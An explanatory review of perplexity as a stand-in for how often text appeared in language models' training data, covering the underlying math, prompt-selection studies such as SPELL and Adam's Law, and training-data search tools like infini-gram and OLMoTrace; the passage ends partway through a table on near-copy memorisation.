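# Perplexity as a proxy for training-data frequency in language models

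## What is perplexity, and what counts as having seen a text?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The higher the probability the model gives to the words that come next, the lower the perplexity. Engineers mostly use it to compare models on the same text. Researchers also use it to compare texts on the same model, taking low perplexity as a sign that a text, or text like it, was common in the model's training data. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed using perplexity this way for prompts, the instructions that users give to a model, in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*.

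A proxy is attractive because the training data are usually unavailable. Companies with closed models do not publish the details of their training, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. Even open data can be hard to search because of their size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on over 15 trillion units of text, and searching a collection that large takes special tools.

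People want to know what was in a model's training data for several reasons. Exposure to the wording or subject of a task may explain why a model does well at it. Test questions that leaked into the training data inflate a model's score, a problem researchers call data contamination. Web text contains phone numbers, email addresses and other private details, and the people concerned may want to know whether a model holds them. Many books in training sets are under copyright, and how to compensate their authors is still an open question.

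### From next-token prediction to the probability of a text

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but other languages often need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin show a German sentence of 12 words that breaks into 27 tokens. In their running example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other tokens the rest.

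These probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The network receives a stretch of real text and outputs its probabilities for the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It adds that token to the context, regardless of what the network predicted, and repeats the step across the whole collection of text. Chat models are then trained further on examples of instructions and preferred answers, so their probabilities no longer reflect the pretraining text alone.

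A model that predicts one token at a time also gives a probability to a whole text. The link is the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the steps together:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". Because every factor is at most 1, the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the factors, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the factors.

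The surprisal of a token is its log-probability with the sign reversed:

surprisal of wᵢ = −log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A token that the model treated as certain has a surprisal of zero, and the figure grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

perplexity = exp( (surprisal of w₁ + … + surprisal of wₙ) / n ) = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

Pretraining also works by minimizing surprisal, which is called cross-entropy loss in that setting. Each copy of a sentence in the training data gives the procedure another chance to lower that sentence's surprisal. This is the basis for the argument that perplexity reflects how often a text appeared in the training data.

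### A perplexity worked out by hand

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (natural logarithm) | Probability of the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.125 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.0125 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.01 |

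The surprisals add up to 4.605, their average is 1.151, and the exponential of that is about 3.16. The other form of the formula gives the same answer, since the fourth root of 1/0.01 is also 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between about three equally likely tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely, any text has a perplexity of exactly 3. If red has a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89.

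Half of the total surprisal in the table comes from the third token. If its probability had also been 0.8, the perplexity would have dropped to 1.88. In a short text, one unusual name can therefore contribute more surprisal than all the words around it, however common those words were in the training data.

Perplexity is also a property of a text and a model together. The textbook reports three simple models trained on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on the same 1.5 million words from that newspaper. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used a single preceding word had 170, and the one that used two had 109. The nearly ninefold difference between the first and the last comes entirely from how much context each model could use.

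### Why the score is an average, and what tokenisers do to it

Perplexity uses a per-token average because a text's total probability depends heavily on its length. A text of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 8 in 10³¹. A text of four tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a total probability of 1 in 10,000, which is far higher even though the model predicted each token less well. The long text has a perplexity of 2 and the short one has a perplexity of 10, where lower means better predicted.

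Because perplexity is averaged per token, it depends on how the text is divided into tokens. The tokeniser, the program that divides it, differs from one model family to another. In the worked example, suppose a second model gives the same text the same total probability, 0.01, but its tokeniser cuts the text into five tokens. Its perplexity is the fifth root of 100, or 2.51, compared with 3.16 for the first model. Vocabulary size also matters. According to *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, a model with more tokens to choose from tends to have a higher perplexity because it spreads its probability more widely.

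The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) uses the number of words. More common today is bits per byte, where a byte is the unit in which computers store text (one for each plain English letter). *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (average surprisal / ln 2)

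If the example text is 20 bytes long, both models now score 0.33.

Bits per byte depends partly on the tokeniser, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested the measure on untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Such models have learned nothing, so they should score the same. But on English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the best score, and two published tokenisers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Unlike per-token perplexity, bits per byte does give equal scores to models that make equal predictions, but part of any gap between two models with different tokenisers may have nothing to do with what they learned.

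For questions about training data, comparing texts under a single model is safer. Even then, the tokeniser has some influence on perplexity. It may split a rare surname into five tokens, where the first is very improbable but the other four are highly predictable from what precedes them and so lower the average surprisal per token.

### Five questions in one

"Has the model seen this?" covers at least five questions, which can have different answers for the same words. Suppose a student's essay, written after the model's training ended, contains the sentence "You miss 100 per cent of the shots you don't take." This is a variant of a much-quoted line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which people usually write with "100%". Suppose also that the student's version, with "per cent" as two words, occurs nowhere in the training data.

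The exact-match count for the student's sentence is zero. Such a count includes only strings that agree character for character or token for token, so it misses a copy that differs by even a curly quotation mark or a line break. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) therefore treats these counts as lower bounds. Each count also applies only to the collection searched. In that study, a sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the training data of one family of models and about ten times in that of another. A text that people know well may therefore be more common in one model's training data than in another's.

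Near-copies and paraphrases probably occurred very often, because the ordinary form of the quotation is so common. But any figure depends on how close a text must be to count. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes one approach, which looks for shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. The student's version and the usual one share the run "of the shots you don't take". In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) set a length, a measure of the difference between two strings and a tolerance, then check whether anything in the training data falls within that tolerance. With the tolerance at zero, this is exact matching again. Neither method would be likely to catch "A shot never taken is a shot missed", which makes the same point with no words in common.

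Membership is the question of whether a particular document was in the training set. The essay was not, since it did not yet exist, and a thousand other pages with the same quotation do not make it a member. Trying to answer the question from the model's behaviour, without the data, is called membership inference. A yes-or-no answer is rather coarse for single sentences, which may have occurred once or ten thousand times, and Nik Khah suggests thinking of exposure as a dose.

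A model has memorised a training text if it stores that particular text, beyond what general knowledge of the language would let it predict. Models do not memorise everything in their training data, and they can memorise a text only if it, or a near-copy, was in that data. The model therefore cannot have memorised the essay as a whole. It may well have memorised the quotation inside it, but getting a model to produce the line is weak evidence of this. Cooper and colleagues found a procedure that made a model produce the line, and also a sentence first spoken long after the model was trained.

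Perplexity directly answers only one of the five questions, whether the text is predictable to the model. For the student's sentence, the answer is almost certainly yes, at least after the first few words. This is commonly called "familiarity", which means only that the probabilities are high, whatever the cause. The student's sentence would score well mainly because of its many near-copies, but a sentence with no close relative in the training data can also score well if its grammar and subject are ordinary. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) identifies this as the main weakness of perplexity as a test of membership, because a good model predicts unseen text well too.

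## Why was perplexity proposed as a stand-in for frequency, and do familiar prompts work better?

Two prompts that ask for the same thing can give very different results. Gonen and colleagues asked OPT 175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022, to sort news articles by topic. It picked the right topic for 40.9% of the articles with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and for 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The team suspected that prompts work better when their wording appeared more often in the model's training data. They had no useful way to count how often it appeared, so they measured perplexity instead.

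### From frequent prompts to low perplexity

Gonen and colleagues reasoned that if a prompt appears often in the training data, either word for word or in some variation, the model learns to assign it a higher probability. This should make it easier for the model to produce the relevant information, so frequent prompts should get better answers. Earlier studies had found higher accuracy on questions whose terms were common in the training data.

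The direct test would be to count how often each prompt appears in the training data and compare the counts with accuracy. As the previous section described, some training data is private, open data is hard to search because of its size (about 180 billion tokens for OPT and 366 billion for Bloom, a multilingual model), and an exact search misses variations. The team still searched OPT's training data for exact matches to the 108 prompts they had prepared for the news task, and found only 9. Because the other 99 all had a count of zero, the team could not use the counts to explain why some prompts did better than others.

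Perplexity avoids all three obstacles. It requires only the model's own probabilities, and it reflects variations because a model trained on many similar questions assigns a high probability to a new one in the same style. Gonen and colleagues therefore proposed it as a proxy for a prompt's "occurrences in some form in the data". Searching is less of an obstacle now than in 2022. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026), for example, counted phrases from prompt templates in about 82 trillion tokens of web text.

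A few months earlier, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had presented a similar idea in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. To classify a Chinese customer review, they put a short template such as "[very/not] pleased" in front of it and let the model choose between the two words. Their method, Perplection, fills the gap with each word in turn, averages the perplexity of the two resulting texts and picks the template with the lowest average. They reasoned that low perplexity indicates a small "language discrepancy", the difference between the prompted text and the model's training text.

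In a pilot on online shopping reviews, the "pleased" template had a perplexity of 14.1 and an accuracy of 73.1%. A deliberately odd template, "[yellow/green] black", had a perplexity of 28.6 and an accuracy of 50.5%, which is about chance. The pilot used only texts of 14 or 15 words, because longer texts had lower perplexity simply because of their length. In the main experiment, Perplection beat a random choice among hand-written templates in 15 of 16 comparisons, but among machine-made templates in only 11 of 16.

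### The experiments on OPT and Bloom

Gonen and colleagues tested OPT with 1.3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters and Bloom with 176 billion. They used seven classification tasks and two word tasks, translating single words and naming opposites. For each task they wrote or collected 4 to 13 prompts, then used GPT-3 to paraphrase them so that no model would be tested on its own wording. They then produced more variants by machine-translating the results into other languages and back into English. Each task ended up with 94 to 178 prompts.

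The perplexity score for a classification prompt covers the task input, such as a news article, and the prompt that follows it, but not the answer. The team averaged this score over 1,000 inputs. They included the input to tie the score to the task. Otherwise, they would have been testing whether a low-perplexity prompt works better on every task, including tasks it does not describe. To measure accuracy, they listed the possible answers in the prompt and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. They also recorded the log-probability of the correct answer, which was the only measure they reported for the two word tasks.

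The table below gives the Spearman correlation between perplexity and accuracy for the classification tasks. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that prompts with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate. SPELL, the team's method, chooses the three prompts with the lowest perplexity. The last two columns show how many percentage points those three gained or lost, on average, against the hand-written prompts.

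| Task | Correlation, OPT 175B | Correlation, Bloom | SPELL, OPT 175B | SPELL, Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.81 | −0.44 | +6.5 | −12.5 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.18 | −0.51 | +10.2 | +10.0 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.42 | −0.21 | −5.7 | +1.0 |
| Emotions | −0.32 | −0.55 | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | −0.02 | −0.26 | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | +0.20 | −0.14 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
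| Offensive tweets | +0.23 | −0.03 | −2.3 | +7.8 |

Most of the correlations are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but their strength varies widely. For OPT 175B, the correlation on AG News is among the strongest in the study, while on film reviews and offensive tweets the less familiar prompts did slightly better. The film review result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the correlation there was also positive, at +0.22, for both of the smaller OPT models.

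The translation results look more consistent. Across nine target languages, OPT 175B's correlations between perplexity and the log-probability of the right translation all fell between −0.57 and −0.62. But the prompts differed only in the name of the language, and pairs of languages shared an average of 8.6 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts. The nine correlations are therefore more like repeated measurements of one result than independent confirmations.

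SPELL gained 1.8 points on average with OPT 175B and 2.3 with Bloom. Much of this comes from Newspop. Without it, the average gain would be about 0.3 points for OPT and 1 point for Bloom. With Bloom, SPELL lost 12.5 points on AG News, even though the correlation there was −0.44. The three prompts it chose averaged 51.0%, close to the 50.3% average for all 108 prompts, while the four hand-written ones averaged 63.5%. A moderate correlation across a hundred prompts is a weak guide to how the three with the lowest perplexity will perform.

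The low-perplexity prompts also varied less in accuracy than the hand-written ones. Their standard deviation was 5.07 points against 6.86 with OPT, and 2.6 against 7.47 with Bloom. Part of this difference comes from comparing three low-perplexity prompts with a larger number of hand-written ones. When the team compared equal numbers, the low-perplexity prompts had standard deviations of 6.32 with OPT and 3.78 with Bloom, so the advantage with OPT mostly disappeared.

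### Quotation marks, length and bad prompts

A plot of the translation results showed two clusters, one for prompts with quotation marks around the words (such as `The word for "dog" in French is "`) and one for prompts without them. The prompts with quotation marks had lower perplexity and better performance, so part of the overall correlation comes from this difference in formatting.

Quotation marks could plausibly produce the correlation between lower perplexity and better performance even if the prompts themselves were not frequent. They make it clear that the sentence is about a word, and an opening mark at the end signals that a single word should come next, which would raise the probability of the right translation. They may also make the prompt easier to predict, since an opening mark usually leads to a closing one. Gonen and colleagues therefore measured the correlations separately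 for prompts with and without quotation marks, using OPT 175B. Among prompts with them, the correlations were still negative, between −0.28 and −0.38, and statistically significant for almost all languages. Among prompts without them, the correlations were weaker. Some of the relationship therefore remains when the formatting is the same.

The team also repeated the analysis with prompt length in place of perplexity and found only weak positive correlations, almost none of them significant, so length alone does not explain why some prompts worked better. Another concern was that automatic paraphrasing might have produced some garbled prompts, which would have high perplexity and perform badly simply because they were garbled. Outside annotators therefore removed unreasonable prompts from the AG News and translation sets. The translation correlations hardly changed. On AG News, the correlation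 between perplexity and the log-probability of the right answer went from −0.68 to −0.54, so bad prompts may account for some of that result but not most of it.

### Perplexity against accuracy, but not against counts

The original argument is that frequent wording lowers perplexity and that familiar wording improves performance. The experiments test only the second claim. Apart from the failed search for exact matches, Gonen and colleagues never compared perplexity with counts of anything in the training data. Even a perfect correlation between perplexity and accuracy would not explain why some prompts had low perplexity. Perplexity could also be an excellent measure of frequency even if familiar prompts worked no better than unfamiliar ones, because frequent wording might not help the model.

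Clear wording could produce the same correlation. In the news example at the start of this section, the better prompt uses the word "label", and a list of possible labels comes right after it. The worse prompt is a question about what the news is "regarding", which invites a free description. The better prompt describes the task more exactly, and a reader who had never seen either prompt would probably do better with it too. If plain and direct questions also tend to be easier to predict, perplexity and accuracy will be correlated even if frequency has no effect of its own.

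Including the task input in the score causes a further difficulty. In the classification tasks the input comes first, so its tokens have the same surprisal whichever prompt follows. Suppose a news article has 40 tokens with an average surprisal of 3.5. One prompt has 10 tokens and another has 20, and both have an average surprisal of 2:

short prompt: (40 × 3.5 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 3.2, a perplexity of 24.5

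long prompt: (40 × 3.5 + 20 × 2) / 60 = 3.0, a perplexity of 20.1

The longer prompt gets the better score even though the model predicted both equally well. The check on length makes it unlikely that this effect produced the main result, but the score still depends on the prompt's length as well as its familiarity.

A comparison of the two largest models also raises doubts. On the classification tasks, OPT 175B and Bloom shared on average 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones. Performance must therefore depend heavily on something that differs between the models and that perplexity mostly doesn't capture.

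### Later tests of whether familiar prompts work better

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) made the most direct challenge in *The language of prompting*. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, rather than generating paraphrases automatically, and varied one feature of the language at a time. "Do you find this movie review positive?" became "Did you find this movie review positive?" or "Is this movie review found positive?", and "review" became "appraisal" or "critique". They ran the prompts on tasks from six datasets, using LLaMA 30B (also a Meta model), two sizes of OPT, and two versions of OPT with further training on instructions (OPT-IML). As in the earlier study, they averaged perplexity over the prompt together with sample inputs, here 500.

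Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation between perplexity and accuracy was negative in 15 and positive in 15. Of the 15 statistically significant correlations, six were negative, meaning that accuracy tended to be higher when perplexity was lower, and nine were positive. They ranged from −0.59 to +0.49.

In the earlier study, Gonen and colleagues also tested two of these combinations, OPT 1.3B and OPT 30B on IMDB film reviews, and found a correlation of +0.22 for both models. Leidinger and colleagues found −0.06 for the smaller model, which was not statistically significant, and −0.37 for the larger one. The main difference was the set of prompts, so the sign of the correlation seems to depend on which wordings researchers compare. Each team's result for the larger model goes against its own general conclusion.

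Leidinger and colleagues also tested word frequency separately, counting how often each synonym occurred in a 14-billion-word web corpus. The results were again mixed. The larger OPT-IML model did better on film reviews when the prompt used rarer words. On IMDB it reached 92.9% with "appraisal" and 88.8% with "review", even though most of its training instructions for this kind of task used "review". But for plain OPT 30B on a second set of film reviews, "review" gave the best result, 80.8%, while "commentary" gave only 64.3%. For the question-answering tasks, the correlation with word frequency was close to zero.

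Both studies used fixed instructions for standard tasks. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) instead tested the kind of request that users actually make of chat models. They took queries from an existing benchmark and gave each one ten paraphrases, which GPT-4 drafted and people corrected. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each answer with one it had written itself. Depending on the wording, Llama-2-70B-chat's average win rate ranged from 9.4% with the worst version of each query to 54.9% with the best.

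Perplexity did not help tell these versions apart. For the Llama models, about 45% of the queries showed little or no correlation between perplexity and answer quality, and the remaining correlations were about as often positive as negative. With only eleven versions per query, chance alone would produce a fair number of moderate correlations, so the even split is the more informative result. A related score that uses only the least probable tokens in the prompt did no better. These were chat models, which had further training after pretraining, so the result is weaker evidence about wording that was common in the pretraining data.

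Some evidence does suggest that prompts with lower perplexity work better. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) describes a method that rewrites a prompt to lower its perplexity. One model proposes the new wording, and the model that will carry out the task steers each word choice towards words it assigns a higher probability. The rewritten prompts performed better on a wide selection of tasks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation among existing prompts because the method changes perplexity deliberately. But making a prompt more probable may also make it clearer, so clearer wording could again explain the improvement.

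Work on newer models has mostly compared different problems rather than versions of the same problem. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) compared the perplexity of mathematics problems with how often a model solved them in 16 attempts. For six models, including Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were between −0.17 and −0.23. These are all in the expected direction but weak, since a correlation of −0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the rankings. Difficulty is also a confounder, because a problem about an obscure topic may be both harder to predict and harder to solve.

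*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported a similar analysis using entropy and found almost no relationship with accuracy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, regardless of which token actually follows. On three sets of mathematics problems, the average correlation between the entropy of the problem and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 0.07. Entropy and perplexity are different measures, so this result does not contradict the weak negative correlations, but it suggests that a model's uncertainty while reading a problem is a poor predictor of whether the model will solve it.

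### Looking for similar text directly

If the frequency explanation is right, better prompts should more closely resemble text in the training data. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) tested a similar prediction without using perplexity. They took 120 tasks and paraphrased each task's instructions in 26 ways, for instance by changing the vocabulary or sentence structure. They tried the paraphrased prompts on five models, including Llama 3 70B and Gemma 7B.

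For each prompt, Wahle and colleagues searched a 350-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, for the most similar passage. They measured similarity by the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Paraphrases that worked better than the original prompt were generally no closer to their nearest passage than the original was to its own. Very close matches were rare, and most of the highly successful paraphrases were no more similar to web text than the originals. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence that paraphrases did better because they had closer training examples.

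This is more direct evidence on the role of training data than any correlation with perplexity. However, the search uses FineWeb in place of the models' actual training data, which may have contained closer matches. It also considers only the single nearest passage, so it measures whether similar text exists but not how common that text is. A phrase that occurs once would get the same score as one that occurs a million times.

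### Common words instead of low perplexity

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, approached the question from the other end. They measured frequency, although in a simplified form, and left perplexity out of the experiments. Their proposed law is that when several texts have the same meaning, models do better with the one whose wording is more frequent. As the training data of many models are private, they took word frequencies from outside collections of text. For a sentence of K words with frequencies f₁ to f_K, the score is the geometric mean:

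sentence frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

This score ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same value. It measures how common the words in a sentence are on average, not how often the sentence, or anything like it, occurs.

To build the test, they had GPT-4o-mini write twenty paraphrases of each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they kept the paraphrases with the highest and lowest scores. Three annotators compared both with the original, and a pair was kept only if all three agreed that the meaning was the same. This left 738 pairs from 1,319 problems.

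Every model tested did better with the common wording. DeepSeek-V3 solved 63.55% of the problems in rare wording and 71.54% in common wording. GPT-4o-mini went from 60.70% to 68.70%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.49% to 88.75%. Common wording helped all seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so size made little difference. The gain on commonsense questions was smaller, about two percentage points. When DeepSeek-V3 translated from English, common wording brought its output closer to a reference translation in 99 of 100 target languages.

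These effects are larger and more consistent than those in the studies of perplexity, but it is hard to say what caused them. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write ten versions with "less common, more complex words" and ten with "more common, simpler words", so frequency and simplicity changed together. The rare versions can also drift in meaning. One sentence in the translation set begins "Feral children may have experienced severe child abuse or trauma", and its rare version begins "Untamed children may have undergone intense child exploitation or mental harm". The annotators accepted the two as equivalent, but "child exploitation" doesn't mean the same thing as "child abuse", and a human translator would probably also do worse with the rare version.

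*Adam's Law* includes several checks on complexity to address this kind of objection. One uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates from word and sentence length how many years of schooling a reader needs. For the mathematics problems, the grade averaged 4.36 for the common versions and 6.35 for the rare ones. The team responds that complexity and frequency are only weakly correlated, at −0.08 for this measure. But the accuracy figures compare two versions of the same problem, and a weak correlation across the whole collection does not remove the average difference of roughly two school years between them.

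The second check is more convincing. For translation, the team selected 144 pairs in which both versions had the same number of layers of phrases within phrases. The common version still scored higher, at 20.8 against 16.0, so complicated sentence structure is unlikely to explain the translation results. But the check does not cover the mathematics problems, and it controls only for grammar. A rare word could still be harder for the model because it is vaguer or slightly wrong in its context, rather than because it was uncommon in training.

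The paper also offers a mathematical argument that connects word frequency to surprisal. It splits the average surprisal of a sentence into three parts:

average surprisal = −ln(sentence frequency) + estimation error + effect of context

The estimation error reflects how far the model's estimates of word frequency are from the true frequencies. The effect of context is the change in a word's surprisal when the preceding words are known. If two paraphrases differ in log frequency by more than the maximum combined size of all these errors, the more frequent one must have the lower average surprisal, and so the lower perplexity.

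That condition is hard to meet. In the *Wall Street Journal* example from the previous section, two words of context lowered perplexity from 962 to 109, a drop of about 2.2 in average surprisal. If context could shift each paraphrase's surprisal by that much in either direction, the proof would apply only if the common version's sentence frequency were almost 80 times that of the rare one. In practice, context usually makes both versions easier to predict, so much of the effect should cancel out, but the proof does not show this. *Adam's Law* also acknowledges in its appendix that lower surprisal does not formally imply better performance on a task. It relies on its experiments for that step, and common words and simple words are hard to separate in them.

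## Can the training data be counted directly, and what do counts miss?

The size of the training data is now the least important of the obstacles that led Gonen and colleagues to measure perplexity instead of counting. Free online tools can count a phrase in trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second. But much training data is still private, and searches for exact copies still miss variations of a phrase.

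### How a suffix array finds every copy

Reading a trillion tokens for every query would take far too long. Counting every phrase in advance isn't practical either, because the number of different phrases grows quickly with their length. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of counts for every five-token sequence would fill 28 terabytes, and it could not give the count of a six-token sequence. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids the table by using a suffix array.

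A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, with the suffixes in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", it looks like this:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 4 | ana |
| 3 | 2 | anana |
| 4 | 1 | banana |
| 5 | 5 | na |
| 6 | 3 | nana |

Suppose we want to count "ana". Each occurrence begins a suffix, and alphabetical order puts those suffixes next to each other. Here they are in rows 2 and 3, so the count is 2, and the starting positions show where the occurrences are. The computer stores only the text and the column of positions, since it can look up any suffix in the text.

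The program finds the first and last matching rows by looking at the middle row, deciding which half the match must be in, and repeating this with that half. With 1.4 trillion rows, this takes about 40 steps.

Infini-gram does the same with tokens instead of letters. Each token takes two bytes, and its entry in the suffix array takes another five, so the index for 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 10 terabytes of disk space. Liu and colleagues built it in about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. Counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of how long or how common it was. They indexed four public collections of training text (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4), with 5 trillion tokens in total.

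### What each tool returns

Infini-gram returns how many times a phrase occurs and which documents contain it. It can also divide one count by another, for example the count of "natural language processing" by the count of "natural language", which gives the share of cases in which "processing" came next. Users can also search for two phrases that occur near each other, by default within 100 tokens. In June 2026, the collections listed on infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page included the training data of three models from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. Each model's data has about 4.6 trillion tokens.

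*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that needs far less storage. It keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text, and works out the missing entries during the search. The index is 44% of the size of the text, while earlier indexes were several times larger than the text. Searches are slower, though, and a query of up to ten characters takes up to 0.4 seconds, while one of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. By July 2026, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page, the service covered the Pile, a filtered web collection called DCLM-baseline, and seven monthly copies of the web from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages. Together these contain about 83 terabytes of text.

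*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a tool that counts documents instead of occurrences. If a slogan appears fifty times on one page, it adds 50 to infini-gram's count but only 1 to a document count. The document count may better measure how widespread a phrase is, but it leaves out the repeated occurrences that the model also trained on.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a search phrase. It first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every twenty tokens of the answer, choosing those that are long or contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. Because of the ten-document limit, the number of documents shown does not measure frequency. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also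 warn against treating a match as the cause of the model's answer.

### Which models have searchable data

A complete count requires the full training data, and few developers release it. Many "open" models, including Meta's Llama family, come with their weights (the trained network's numbers) but not the training text. Ai2 is the main exception among developers of larger models. In its November 2025 announcement of *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data", and the programmer Simon Willison noted that the new models work with OLMoTrace. But Infini-gram's June 2026 list did not yet include their data, so anyone who wanted counts had to build an index. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five smaller, fully open models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with checkpoints saved during training.

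For other models, researchers can search a public collection as a substitute, as Wahle and colleagues did with FineWeb. This is risky because even an ordinary phrase can be more than twice as frequent in one collection as in another, although both consist largely of web text. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2.35 million times in RedPajama and 3.20 million times in DCLM-baseline, or about 1.7 and 0.7 times per million tokens, respectively.

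### What an exact count leaves out

Even with the right corpus, a count of exact matches can miss paraphrases the model learned from, as the Gretzky quotation showed. A search for "Paris" near "France" can find many ways of stating that Paris is the capital of France, but it also finds many sentences about other things.

Small changes can also break up a long match. For example, a programmer can rename a variable throughout a program without changing what it does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after such renaming. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, because few of them contained a renamed variable. It did much worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because the renamed variables cut the code into short pieces that many unrelated documents also contained.

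Tokenisers cause further mismatches. Infini-gram finds only matches that line up with whole tokens, so a search for "a" counts the word "a" and not the letter. Most of its indexes use Llama 2's tokeniser, which may differ from that of the model under study. On the same sample of 13 million documents, Llama 2's tokeniser produces 9.2 billion tokens and Ai2's OLMo tokeniser produces 8.0 billion. Infini-gram mini avoids these mismatches by searching characters, but it still treats "Paris" and "PARIS" as different strings.

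Developers also cut the training data into pieces of fixed length, and a cut can fall in the middle of a passage. The search counts that copy even though the model never processed it whole. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, cuts would split about 5% of the copies of a 100-token passage in long documents. The effect is negligible for short phrases.

Repetition during training matters more. A corpus index normally contains each document once, but developers often train on some or all of the data several times. *Dolma* (2024) mentions one model, StableLM 2, that went through its 2 trillion tokens twice. Doubling everything leaves the ranking of phrases unchanged, but developers may also repeat only the sources they consider most valuable. The number of times a model reads a phrase is then:

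exposures = (occurrences in source 1 × passes over source 1) + (occurrences in source 2 × passes over source 2) + …

Counting a phrase in the training data can miss how often the model was trained on it, because developers may repeat some sources. Suppose a developer trains a model once on a set of web pages and four times on an encyclopedia. One phrase occurs 300 times in the web pages and 100 times in the encyclopedia, and another occurs 390 times and 10 times. Both have a count of 400, but the first appears 700 times during training and the second only 430 times. OLMoTrace's index misses some repetition of this kind, because OLMo's developers used some sources in pretraining and again in a later stage called mid-training, and the index includes those sources only once.

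### How much a near-copy is worth

A count could include near-copies, but then someone has to decide how much each one should contribute. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured this for memorisation. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin for each one. If the coin came up heads, they added the passage and several altered versions of it to a model's training data. After further training, they tested how well the model's probabilities separated the passages they had added from those they had left out. They then repeated the experiment with exact copies, to find how many of those would have had the same effect:

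value of a near-copy = equivalent number of exact copies / number of near-copies

A value of 1 means a near-copy contributes as much as an exact copy, and a value of 0 means it contributes nothing. The table shows results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of one near-copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between each run of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
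| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
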